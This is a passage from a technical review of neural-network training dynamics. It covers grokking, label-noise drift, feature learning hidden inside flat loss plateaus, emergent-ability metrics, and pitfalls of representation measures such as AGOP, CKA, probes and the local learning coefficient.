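The explanations may be partly compatible, because weight decay changes the kernel and can push a network out of lazy training. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a fivefold increase in weight decay removed the delay, and nearly tripling α brought it back. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training that first converges quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly toward the rich one. The late drop in test error that Nishiyama and Imaizumi calculated for diagonal linear networks has the same two stages. But *What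 Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

A late drop in test error is not enough to show that a representation has changed. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, where the features are fixed. This could happen if, for example, new inputs vary equally in all directions but the training inputs happen to have only a hundredth of the usual variance in one direction. An error in the weights along that direction would add a hundred times less to the training loss than to the test loss, and would take a hundred times as long to disappear as an error along the other directions.

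### Noise that moves a network along its solutions

Without weight decay, gradient flow on squared error stops once the network fits the data exactly. Li and colleagues showed that noise in the training steps can keep the weights moving, and that this motion can have a definite direction. They paid particular attention to label noise, which adds a random +δ or −δ to the label at every step.

Since this noise averages to zero, one might expect the weights to wander at random. A network with two weights shows why they don't. Let f = abx, with a single training input x = 1 and label 1, so that every solution satisfies ab = 1. At learning rate η, each step adds ηrb to a and ηra to b, where r is the current error including the noise. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

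new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) · old (a² − b²)

The terms proportional to r cancel, so the sign of the noise doesn't matter. As long as η²r² is small, every step with a nonzero error brings a² and b² closer together.

Suppose η = 0.01, δ = 0.1, and training starts from the solution a = 2, b = 0.5. When noise moves ab away from 1, the gradient pulls it back within roughly 25 to 50 steps, so the output typically stays within about 1.5% of the label. The difference a² − b² takes about 700,000 steps to halve, and the loss on the true label averages about 0.0001 or less throughout.

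Li and colleagues proved a general version of this result for very small learning rates η. The noise makes the weights jitter around the surface of solutions. The gradient corrects deviations from the surface in about 1/η steps, but nothing corrects movement along it. The jitter doesn't average out completely, because the steepness of the loss varies from place to place. This leaves a push of order η² per step along the surface, which moves the weights a substantial distance after about 1/η² steps.

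Label noise pushes the weights toward flatter solutions, where the total curvature of the loss is lower. For squared error, the total curvature at a solution is the average of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² over the training inputs, which is the average diagonal entry of the neural tangent kernel. In the two-weight example, this curvature equals a² + b² and falls from 4.25 to 2.

The drift in this example is irrelevant to the task. It changes how the product ab is divided between the two weights, but the network keeps making essentially the same prediction for every input.

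In a diagonal linear network, the same kind of drift can determine whether the network predicts new data well. Li and colleagues studied a target that depends on only κ of the d inputs. When the inputs are ±1, the flattest solution has the smallest sum of absolute weights, and it recovers the sparse target if there are enough examples. They proved that training with label noise finds this solution with on the order of κ ln d examples, even when the initial weights are large enough for lazy training. For κ = 10 and d = 10,000, κ ln d is about 92.

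Without noise, a network that stays lazy needs on the order of d examples to reach low test error. When it trains on n Gaussian examples, at least a fraction 1 − n/d of its initial test error remains on average. With d = 10,000 and n = 1,000, at least 90% remains. Label noise can remove this error after the network has fitted the training data, so the improvement barely shows in the training loss.

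The general theorem assumes a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and the proof of better generalization covers only the diagonal model. Sampling small random batches doesn't produce this drift once a network fits every label exactly, because the gradient of the squared error is then zero for every individual example.

### Representational drift at stable performance

Neuroscientists use the term representational drift for gradual changes in neural responses while an animal's performance stays stable. Artificial networks can behave similarly. If the noise is equally strong in all weight directions, the equations of Li and colleagues contain both a systematic push and a random walk along the surface of solutions. Braun and colleagues used a similar random walk in linear networks.

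The simplest kind of drift is a rotation of the hidden activations that the output layer undoes. A readout that is refit with the same limit on its weights reaches the same error before and after the rotation, so the features are no better or worse. An output layer saved from before the rotation would fail on the new activations, but only because it no longer matches them.

Stable performance does not show that a change is irrelevant to the task. During circuit formation in the modular-addition transformer, the test loss was as flat as the training loss while the network built the algorithm that later solved the task. The restricted loss distinguishes this from drift unrelated to the task, because it measures how well one part of the network's output would already perform without the memorised remainder.

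## Learning the relevant input directions within a measured plateau

Three preprints from 2026 track the loss while it stays within a stated band and separately measure the features over the same steps. Akash Kumar (not the Tanishq Kumar of the grokking experiments) is the sole author of *Awakening of the Buddha* and *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, and wrote *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* with Karthik Sankaranarayanan.

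The three studies share a first author and much of their method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. All three disclose that AI tools helped develop the proofs and experiments. In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar adds that AI-assisted reviews and numerical checks are not formal verification.

### Every teacher direction at a loss near one

Earlier work on ReLU networks had shown that neurons turn toward a few directions before the loss falls, but those directions can be the wrong ones for the task. In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar proves that for certain teachers a network finds every relevant direction during the plateau. The student is

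f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The inputs have d independent Gaussian components. All weights and biases start small and random, and ordinary gradient descent trains them together. The gradients are exact averages over all possible inputs, as if the training data were unlimited. The teacher applies the same function q to r perpendicular input directions and adds the results:

y = (1/√r) Σᵢ q(uᵢ·x)

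The simplest choice is q(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6. Its Hermite expansion has no linear or quadratic term, so its information exponent is 3 and the early signal is weak. The labels have a mean square of 1, so a network with zero output has a loss of 1.

The main theorem concerns a plateau where the loss stays within a preset tolerance of 1. With high probability, the features improve during this plateau as shown in the table.

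| Quantity | At the start | At a fixed time on the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of the weakest teacher direction | At most 0.25 | At least 0.75 |
| Error after a readout refit | Above 0.9999 | Below 0.6001 |

The alignment score, based on the average gradient outer product (AGOP), is low if even one direction is missing. This score rises by at least 1/2, and the refit error falls by more than 0.399. Later in the same run, the network's own loss falls below every value it had on the plateau.

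However, that later fall may be very small. For a teacher with a single cubic direction, the published formula guarantees a fall of only about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The real fall may be far larger, but the theorem doesn't show that the network later solves the task.

### How direction separates from amplitude

The loss depends on the size of the network's output, while the alignment score and the refit do not. Expanding the square in the loss gives

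L = 1 − 2 E[y f(x)] + E[f(x)²]

If the output has a root-mean-square size of ε, the loss can differ from 1 by at most 2ε + ε². With the initial weights in Kumar's main experiments, ε starts at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the output can grow more than ten-million-fold before the loss can differ from 1 by more than 1%.

Multiplying all weights and biases by a constant c multiplies the output by c² but changes neither the AGOP's eigenvectors nor the refit, which normalises each hidden unit first. Both measures can therefore detect neurons whose weights change direction while still tiny. Only the alignment score also changes when some neurons grow more than others.

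For a cubic teacher, the biases are essential. Let z = u·x be the input along a teacher direction. The average product of a neuron's activation and the teacher's cubic is

E[max(0, z + b) (z³ − 3z)] = −b φ(b)

where φ is the standard normal density. A neuron without a bias has no correlation with the cubic, so nothing makes its output weight grow, even if it already points exactly along u. For a fixed combined length of weights and bias, the correlation is strongest when the bias is about 0.79 times the length of the weights.

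For each teacher direction, a wide enough random network contains some neurons that point close to it and have a suitable bias. The proof shows that the contribution of these neurons comes to dominate the AGOP, even though other neurons have output weights with the wrong sign.

These conditions are far from ordinary training. The teacher must be a combination of cubics, or damped versions of them, with nearly equal positive weights. A second theorem allows unequal weights but uses a different measure of the refit. The width must be large enough to include rare combinations of direction and bias, and the initial weights and the training steps may have to be exponentially small. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, so it doesn't give the number of examples a real network would need.

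### Twenty-one teachers

Kumar then trained small networks on 21 teachers, with 50 random initializations for each. Each network had 16 inputs and 32 hidden units, and each teacher depended on two input directions. The theorem requires more than 64 inputs for two directions, so the experiments illustrate the effect without testing the theorem.

One teacher was proportional to SiLU(x₁)x₂, where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The theorem doesn't cover this teacher because its two directions interact. By update 200 of 20,000, the average alignment of the weakest direction had risen from 0.028 to 0.986 and the average refit error had fallen from 0.829 to 0.455, while the loss stayed near 1. A new output layer could already remove 17% of the loss using the random initial features, and after 200 updates it could remove another 37 percentage points. The refit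 error didn't fall steadily, and because the two measures were averaged separately, the averages can't show that both improved in every run.

Many neurons responded to a mixture of x₁ and x₂. For a related teacher proportional to (x₁² − 1)x₂, Kumar proves that the error cannot fall below 0.25 without such mixing, that is, if every neuron's weights within the teacher's plane lie along one of two shared perpendicular axes. A researcher who looked for one neuron per teacher direction could therefore miss that the network had found the whole subspace.

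The alignment score can rise without any feature learning, because the AGOP depends on the output layer as well as on the hidden features. This can happen at a nearly constant loss even in a linear model with no hidden layer. Take f(x) = w·x with whitened inputs and a teacher direction β of length one, and let w start at right angles to β with length 10⁻⁶. Under gradient flow, dw/dt = β − w. At time 0.0001, the squared cosine between w and β is already 0.9999, while the loss has fallen by only 0.02%. The features are the raw inputs, which do not change, so refitting w would give the same error at both times. The theorem's improvement in refit error is therefore better evidence of feature learning than the alignment is.

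Kumar also studied gated units of the form a SiLU(w·x + b)(z·x + c), in which three trainable factors multiply one another. If their initial scale is ε and the teacher has a linear or quadratic part, the leading AGOP direction approaches the teacher's subspace in a time of order 1/ε, during which the loss changes by at most order ε³. For a teacher whose lowest-degree part is cubic, the time is of order 1/ε² and the change in loss is of order ε⁴. Smaller initial weights thus delay the alignment itself, as they do in deep linear networks. The result guarantees alignment of only one direction and does not establish whether the network's own loss later falls.

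### Training steps that never shrink

The plateaus above occur before the output is large enough to matter. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* describes plateaus that occur because the optimiser keeps overshooting.

The optimiser in question is a simplified form of Muon. It factors the gradient g of a weight matrix into its singular value decomposition, g = AΣBᵀ, and then drops the singular values Σ:

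new W = W − η Polar(g), where Polar(g) = ABᵀ

A gradient with singular values 3 and 0.001 gives a step in which both are 1, before scaling by the learning rate η. The length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so the step has length η√M, where M is the number of nonzero singular values. A gradient a thousand times smaller gives a step of the same length. With M = 50 and η = 1.5, every step has length 10.6.

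For a single weight, the polar factor is the sign of the gradient. Let z be the weight's signed distance from its best value, and suppose the loss is z² and each step moves z by η toward zero. With η = 0.3 and a start at z = 1, z moves to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, and then alternates between 0.1 and −0.2 forever. The loss alternates between 0.01 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.025 over two steps.

In general, z ends up alternating between some value a and a − η, with a mean loss of

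½ [a² + (η − a)²] ≥ η²/4

The mean is lowest when a = η/2, where it equals 0.0225 for η = 0.3. Halving η reduces this floor to a quarter. Ordinary gradient descent with a stable step would reach zero loss on the same problem, so the floor comes from the optimiser, not the task.

A second weight can keep learning while the first oscillates. Suppose the second input varies much less than the first, so that the loss is z₁² + 0.001 z₂². For a single vector of weights, the polar factor is the gradient divided by its length. If z₁ alternates between 0.15 and −0.15, it accounts for nearly all of that length, and z₂ shrinks by 0.2% per step. In the table, the teacher depends only on the second input, with a weight of one.

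| Step | Weight on the relevant input | Squared cosine with the teacher | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.0235 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.594 | 0.0232 |
| 500 | 0.63 | 0.947 | 0.0226 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.977 | 0.0225 |

The student learns the teacher's direction almost completely, but the loss falls by only 4%. Kumar proves a similar result for any number of inputs if the leading weight starts close to the symmetric cycle and the other weights contribute little to the gradient. In simulations from general starting points, the weights settled into lopsided cycles with a higher mean loss, but the alignment still improved.

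The improvement requires part of the weights to be outside the cycle, because once all the weights repeat every two steps, so does everything computed from them. The example is also a linear model with fixed features, and the oscillation hides slow learning of a low-variance input.

### Oscillation in networks with hidden units

To see whether hidden features also keep improving, Kumar trained ReLU networks with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 30 to 80 units. The teacher networks depended on 4 to 20 input directions and used ReLU units or a smooth alternative, GELU or SiLU. Training ran for 8,000 polar steps on 15,000 fixed examples, with step sizes near the limit of stable training. In the 15 settings examined most closely, the loss rose and fell in almost perfect alternation.

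The next table sorts all 33 settings by what happened to the weakest teacher direction in the second half of training. Each value is a median over five random seeds.

| Second half of training | Settings | Final alignment of the weakest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment kept rising | 26 | 0.42–0.99 |
| Alignment was complete by the midpoint | 3 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Alignment fell slightly | 1 | 0.67 |
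| Alignment rose, but the direction was still missing at the end | 3 | 0.07–0.10 |

All three failures had ReLU teachers with 16 or 20 directions. In a run with a 20-direction SiLU teacher, the loss rose from 1.92 to 2.06 over the second half even though the weakest alignment improved by 0.43.

Kumar also tested whether the learned directions were useful by projecting the hidden weights onto the network's own leading AGOP directions and refitting the output layer, without using the teacher. In six ReLU settings where the loss was flat and alignment grew, the network's loss late in training was about 5 to 11 times the refitted loss, so the network contained directions that could support a much better predictor. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap arose on the plateau, because the output weights were fixed until the refit. The projection also changes the hidden features, so the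 output layer may not have been the only limit on the loss.

In long runs with ReLU teachers, 83–90% of the AGOP's total strength lay in the teacher's subspace, compared with only 29–50% of the squared weights. The weights alone would have been misleading, because the large weights outside the subspace had little overall effect on how the output depended on the input.

### Turning a plateau on and off

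In deeper networks, Kumar could control the loss and the features partly independently by choosing which layers to train. The networks had residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, and Kumar again kept the output layer fixed. At depths of 4, 8, 16 and 24, training only the first layer with polar steps kept the averaged loss within 5% in almost all runs. Over the same steps, the alignment of the weakest teacher direction rose by 0.38 to 0.53.

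At depth 8, training the later layers with steps between 1/53 and 1/3.3 of the first layer's step lowered the loss by 8–14%. Freezing these layers halfway through a run started a plateau, and unfreezing them ended one. This is causal evidence that the plateau in these networks depends on the later layers being unable to adapt to the first. The contrast was weaker when the later layers took steps as large as the first layer's, because the loss then fell by a median of only 4.7%, which would also fit within a 5% band.

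The effect also depends on the optimiser. When Kumar trained the first layer alone with gradient descent or Adam after partial pretraining, the features usually aligned quickly, but the loss fell too. Practical Muon differs from the simplified version because it adds momentum, which averages recent gradients, and only approximates the polar factor, using a few steps of Newton–Schulz iteration. Both changes disrupted the combination of flat loss and improving features in the deep networks, although a more accurate iteration preserved it. Results for transformers and convolutional networks are limited, so these experiments don't establish that practical Muon training produces such plateaus.

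### Exact recovery in an infinitely wide network

Kumar's theorem for ReLU networks trained with polar steps covers a plateau caused by a small output, not by oscillation. The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer and fixed output weights proportional to a small constant α. The output is therefore also proportional to α, but α barely affects how fast the hidden weights move, because polar steps discard the gradient's scale.

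The top r eigenvectors of the AGOP come to span exactly the teacher's r-dimensional subspace while the loss is still within 1% of its initial value, and the time this takes doesn't depend on α. The loss takes a time proportional to 1/α to fall by at least about 3% of its initial value. Halving the output weights therefore doubles the time to the loss drop without delaying the recovery of the subspace.

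Exact recovery follows partly from symmetry, so it is a weaker result than it sounds. The inputs and initial weights are distributed identically along every direction outside the teacher's subspace, so an infinitely wide network must treat all those directions alike. As soon as its output depends slightly more on every teacher direction than on the others, the alignment score is exactly 1. The theorem guarantees that this difference is positive but doesn't give its size. The proof doesn't cover finite networks, which lack this symmetry.

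### Correct answers at a constant positive loss

In classification, a flat loss needs neither a tiny output nor large oscillations. Networks that choose between several answers usually train on cross-entropy, which for one example is

loss = ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_c))

where the sum runs over the wrong answers c, and m_c is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the score of c. The answer is correct as soon as every m_c is positive, but the loss approaches zero only when they are all large. With 31 possible answers, a network that gives the right one a probability of 23% and each wrong one 2.6% is always correct, yet its loss is about 1.47.

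Such a network would normally lower its loss further by making its scores larger. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan limited this growth with weight decay. In their main experiment, each update multiplies the output weights by 0.994 and adds a step of length 0.03, so their length cannot settle above 0.03/0.006 = 5. The hidden weights also decay, and they take polar steps rescaled to a fixed length of 0.03. All weights therefore keep moving even when the loss is nearly constant.

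The task was modular addition, as in the grokking experiments, so Kumar and Sankaranarayanan could measure how much the hidden activations depend on the sum a + b. They average each hidden unit's activation over all pairs with the same sum. The Fourier fraction is the total variance of these averages across hidden units, divided by the total variance of the activations themselves. A unit scores 1 if it depends only on the sum and 0 if it depends only on a. The product cos ωa · cos ωb scores ½, because it equals half of cos(ω(a + b)) plus half of cos(ω(a − b)).

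For addition modulo 31, a random activation pattern would score about 0.03, while an ideal network with squared activations, trained on all pairs, would reach only 0.4. A modest score can therefore still reflect substantial structure.

### A window fixed before the runs

The main experiment trained a network with 512 hidden ReLU units on addition modulo 31, using a random 80% of the pairs. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fixed the settings and a window from update 4,500 to 12,000 before drawing 20 new initializations and training sets. All 20 runs classified every training pair correctly throughout the window, and their losses varied by 6.33% to 7.81%.

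| Measure | Start of window | End of window |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 0% | 91.7–98.4% |
| Fourier fraction | 0.018–0.020 | 0.115–0.116 |

A readout refitted on the training pairs alone reached 90% held-out accuracy by update 6,500 in every run. The network itself reached that accuracy between updates 9,631 and 11,665, more than 3,000 updates later. The features already supported correct answers on held-out pairs while the network was still getting most of them wrong.

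The Fourier fraction rose mostly because other activity shrank. The total variance of the hidden activations fell to about a fifth of its value at the start of the window, while the part that depends on the sum grew by only 22–31%. This resembles the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. It also makes the refit harder to interpret. The refit's penalty had a fixed strength, so it had more effect as the activations shrank, and some of the refit's improvement may come from this change of scale rather than from better features.

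The window was fixed in advance, so it could not have been chosen to suit the 20 runs. The settings, however, came from a search. The first 96 runs, modulo 17, found no settings that met the requirements. A further 48 runs, modulo 23 and 31, produced the chosen ones, and the selection rule used held-out accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the effect is reproducible under these settings, but it does not show that the effect is common.

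The loss was still somewhat informative, since the averaged loss fell by 1.5–3.4% as held-out accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan therefore registered a stricter test modulo 23, which required held-out accuracy to reach 90% before the loss had fallen by more than 0.5% from its highest point in the window. Only 10 of 20 runs passed, short of the required 18. All 20 runs in a new set passed a second registered test, which lowered the accuracy threshold to 50%.

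### Deeper networks and a transformer

Networks with three, four and five hidden layers also recovered held-out accuracy at a nearly flat loss. A run passed the test if at least three quarters of its rise in accuracy happened while the averaged loss stayed within about 3% of its late peak. Of 40 runs at each depth, 40, 39 and 38 passed, respectively. None passed when Kumar and Sankaranarayanan changed the modulus from 31 to 23, doubled the width, or replaced the polar steps with normalised gradients. With normalised gradients, the networks still learned to add, but their loss kept falling while they learned.

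A one-block transformer trained on addition modulo 113 needed another intervention for its loss to stay flat or rise. The network multiplied its scores by a trainable factor, which the training procedure slowly reduced from 2 toward 1, making its answers less confident. All ten runs passed a similar test, and the averaged training loss rose by a median of 33% while accuracy improved on held-out pairs whose mirror image was not in the training set. The loss failed to fall because the factor kept shrinking. Without it, the loss fell by 7–10% as held-out accuracy rose, and no run passed when the factor was held constant.

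The ordinary refit reached 50% accuracy a median of 1,200 updates after this transformer, whereas in the smaller network it was ahead. It gave equal weight to all 56 frequencies of the task, although the transformer's features contained only 7 to 13 of them at that point. When restricted to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data, the refit was about 700 updates ahead. A refit can therefore perform poorly because it reads the features the wrong way, even when they contain useful information.

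### Theorems with the solution built in

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that correct answers on the training data, a nearly flat loss, a rising Fourier fraction and late generalization can occur together. Their two theorems assume specially constructed initial weights, whereas the experiments start from random weights.

The construction in the first theorem contains a group of hidden units that already classifies every training pair correctly by a small margin. Other units respond only to held-out pairs and initially push the network's output for those pairs toward wrong answers. As these units decay, held-out accuracy rises from zero to one. The loss stays within 0.0201 of ln p, its value for uniform guessing, while the Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998. The network doesn't learn to add during the plateau, because the units that compute the answer are present from the start.

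The theorem holds for every prime modulus p ≥ 101, but it requires at least p(p² + 3)/2 hidden units, or 515,302 for p = 101. It also uses a special training set, the pairs whose difference b − a is a nonzero square modulo p.

The second theorem allows a random training set and any positive loss level, however small. The loss stays within 5% of that level throughout the window. The refit becomes accurate after one update, but the network becomes accurate only at the end of the window. The initial features can already represent every function of the two numbers, so the refit improves because training changes which function the refit selects, not because the network acquires new ones. The network has width p²(p − 1)², and the theorem holds only for sufficiently large p, without giving an explicit threshold.

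Neither theorem shows that ordinary training can reach the constructed starting points. In another experiment, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used the first theorem's training set and similar update settings, with p = 101, but with 512 hidden units and random initial weights. In the 20 runs with the two smaller of the four main step sizes for the output layer, the refit classified every held-out pair correctly after 40,000 updates. The networks themselves classified only 25–47% of those pairs correctly and still misclassified 2 to 14 training pairs. Their loss had stayed within about 1.5% of the value for uniform guessing.

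## How to read a flat loss curve

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew what the network had to learn, so they could compare its features with a teacher's directions, a hidden set of bits or the frequencies of modular addition. But someone watching an ordinary training run usually has only the loss and some saved checkpoints.

It helps to check first whether the loss is really flat. Plotting it on both linear and logarithmic axes shows changes hidden by the choice of scale, but not those hidden by averaging. A language model's loss is an average over a huge number of tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is a closing bracket, and the model's loss on these tokens falls from 5 to 0.5. The average loss then falls by 0.0045, or 0.15% if it was 3. If the loss on all other tokens rises by 0.0045, the average hardly changes.

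A small change in a large loss is easier to see if every checkpoint is evaluated on the same held-out tokens and the plot shows the difference in loss from the first checkpoint of the plateau. Because the tokens are the same, most of the variation between easy and hard tokens cancels in the subtraction. A logarithmic loss axis doesn't reveal such a change, because it magnifies differences between small losses.

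### Splitting the loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss by example and also by direction in weight space. When the weights move by Δθ, the loss on an example x changes by about

ΔL(x) ≈ Σ_b (b·∇L(x)) (b·Δθ)

where b runs over a set of perpendicular directions. Their method, POLCA, uses directions in which the loss curves strongly, and therefore adds a second-order term. Summing the contributions over training gives a separate loss curve for each example and direction. If movement along one direction lowers an example's loss by 0.3 and movement along another raises it by 0.3, the ordinary loss curve stays flat while both of these curves move.

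Researchers tested the method on a three-layer transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. The average loss levelled off at about step 1,000. They grouped output tokens with similar curves and looked for groups in which the main change began after that step.

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a late change |
|---|---|---|
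| Ordinary loss of each token | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| Loss split by POLCA directions | 97% | 35.5% |

The ordinary loss curves were enough to separate the digit positions, but not the tokens that required carrying a one.

In a 40-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, many groups corresponded to grammatical constructions. Along one direction, the loss changed in opposite ways for two similar-looking kinds of noun phrase: those that rename the noun before them and those that are items in a list. Averaging the loss over both kinds would have hidden much of this change.

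The 35.5% doesn't measure how common hidden learning is. The method dates a change by the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a smooth curve has such a point. Kangaslahti and colleagues also discarded directions along which the average loss rose, and then discarded tokens whose loss rose along the remaining directions. In the arithmetic task, this second filter removed 47% of the tokens on average. If two contributions cancel on the same example, the model's prediction for that example is no better than before. The experiments covered only small models, because the method needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute.

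Splitting the loss by example alone takes much less computation. Baherwani and colleagues tested most abilities on single prompts because an ability appeared at slightly different times on different prompts, so averaging over prompts would have made each sudden improvement look gradual.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Suppose an observer finds an ability that appeared suddenly while the loss was flat. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with a probability of about pᴸ. For answers of five tokens, the two ways of scoring look very different:

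| Chance of getting a token right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models of the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. On problems with longer answers, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of token errors fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent.

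Their experiments compared models of different sizes rather than checkpoints of one model, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) did use checkpoints, from models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On two multiple-choice exams and two sets of maths problems, all three models performed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2. On the exams, the improvement still came late when the researchers replaced accuracy with two continuous scores, one of which was the probability of the right answer.

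Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reply differently in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small transformers of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, yet at many sizes the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in each answer. The researchers also reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, in 80 random ways and continued training. The resulting models again split into two groups when measured by their loss on exam questions. Individual models can therefore jump in performance even if the probability of success changes smoothly with size.

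The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still show jumps under the metrics Schaeffer and colleagues prefer, so the objection explains many reported jumps but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that, before calling a jump real, researchers replace exact-match scores with continuous ones, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts and remove any worked examples from them.

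Measures of the representation can create apparent jumps as well. Suppose the irrelevant part of a weight vector has length 1 and the relevant part grows tenfold in each period, from 0.01 to 0.1, 1 and 10. The squared cosine between the weight vector and the relevant direction then goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. It seems to jump in the middle, although the relevant part grew at the same rate throughout.

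### What each measurement needs and misses

| Measurement | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel alignment | Labels, and gradients or activations on a fixed sample | It rises for memorised labels, and an unchanging part of the kernel can keep it low |
| Similarity of activations between checkpoints | The same inputs at both checkpoints | It shows change but not whether the change helps |
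| AGOP | Input gradients, and the relevant directions if they are known | It can change when only the output layer changes |
| Probe or readout refit | Labels and held-out data | Random features can be enough, or the probe may have the wrong form |
| Circuit-specific measure | Knowledge of the mechanism | Researchers often choose it after seeing the result |
| Loss decomposition | Frequent checkpoints and a choice of directions | Opposite contributions can cancel in the real prediction |
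| Local learning coefficient | Random sampling of weights around each checkpoint | It depends on the sampler's settings |

High kernel alignment on training data doesn't guarantee good predictions on new data. Canatar and Pehlevan, in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, compared 36 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one of them, the last two layers aligned almost perfectly with the training labels, but test accuracy was only 75.2%. Across the networks, test accuracy had a correlation of 0.53 with alignment on training images and 0.85 with alignment on test images. Using momentum in the optimiser had a correlation of 0.94 with alignment on training images but only 0.45 with test accuracy. It is therefore better to measure alignment on held-out data and to compare only checkpoints from runs with the same settings.

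Similarity scores between checkpoints can fall after a harmless rotation of the activations. Suppose two hidden units have activations of (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) on four inputs. After a quarter turn, each unit has the other's old activations, apart from sign. The correlation of each unit with its earlier self falls from 1 to 0, but centred kernel alignment (CKA) stays at 1. Computing both scores therefore helps to distinguish rotation from other changes. Uniform rescaling doesn't change CKA either, so detecting it requires a separate record of the activations' average size.

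CKA can also miss important changes, because directions with little variance hardly affect it. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) removed the ten strongest directions from the last-layer activations of Pythia-1B, and its accuracy on science questions went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 22.5%. A score determined mostly by the strongest directions could therefore miss nearly everything this task depends on.

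*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) finds important checkpoints in language-model training by comparing the mid-layer activations of all pairs of checkpoints and tracking accuracy on the task of interest. It then fits a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared by the selected checkpoints, to see which features appear, persist or vanish.

Reading the relevant directions from the weights would be convenient, because the AGOP requires gradients with respect to the inputs. *Gradient descent induces alignment between weights and the pre-activation tangents* analyses why the weights and the AGOP become correlated early in training, and proposes a centred comparison that is robust to the initial scale. But the correlation isn't always strong. In Akash Kumar's long runs with polar steps, the AGOP was far more concentrated on the teacher's directions than the squared weights were.

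Refits and probes need controls because they can reduce error even when there is nothing to learn. Fitting 500 random features to 1,000 random labels by least squares removes about half of the error on those examples, but on new examples the fit's error is about twice that of always predicting zero. An improvement from a refit is therefore meaningful only when measured on held-out data and compared with the same refit on the untrained network. Repeating the refit with shuffled labels shows whether the procedure leaks information.

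If researchers try enough measures, at least one will probably rise during any plateau. If 100 independent measures each have a 5% chance of rising through noise alone, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the measure on one run and testing it on new seeds, over a window fixed in advance.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how many ways the weights can change slightly without raising the loss. It requires no feature labels or knowledge of the mechanism. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. For a minimum w*, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors, and λ is the LLC.

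With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight is free and λ = ½. If the loss is w₁⁴, then λ = ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the three regions by factors of 10,000, 100 and 10. A lower LLC means the weights have more freedom, and one can also read it as a simpler solution.

For the network with loss ½(1 − w₂w₁)², the solutions form a curve, and the LLC (λ) is ½ at every point on it. Moving scale from one layer to the other therefore doesn't change the LLC, so a change in the LLC can, at least in theory, rule out a harmless rescaling as the explanation.

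Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network, so researchers sample weights around the checkpoint and see how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

The probability of sampling w is proportional to exp(−nβℓ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²), where ℓ is the loss on n examples. The constant β sets how strongly the loss restricts the samples, and γ keeps them close to the checkpoint. For a single weight with loss ½hw², the estimate is

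½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

Each steep direction adds ½ and each flat one adds nothing. The border between steep and flat is at a curvature of about γ/(nβ). *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, which puts the border near 0.0003. Raising γ to 1 would move it to 0.03, and directions with curvature between these two values would largely stop adding to the total.

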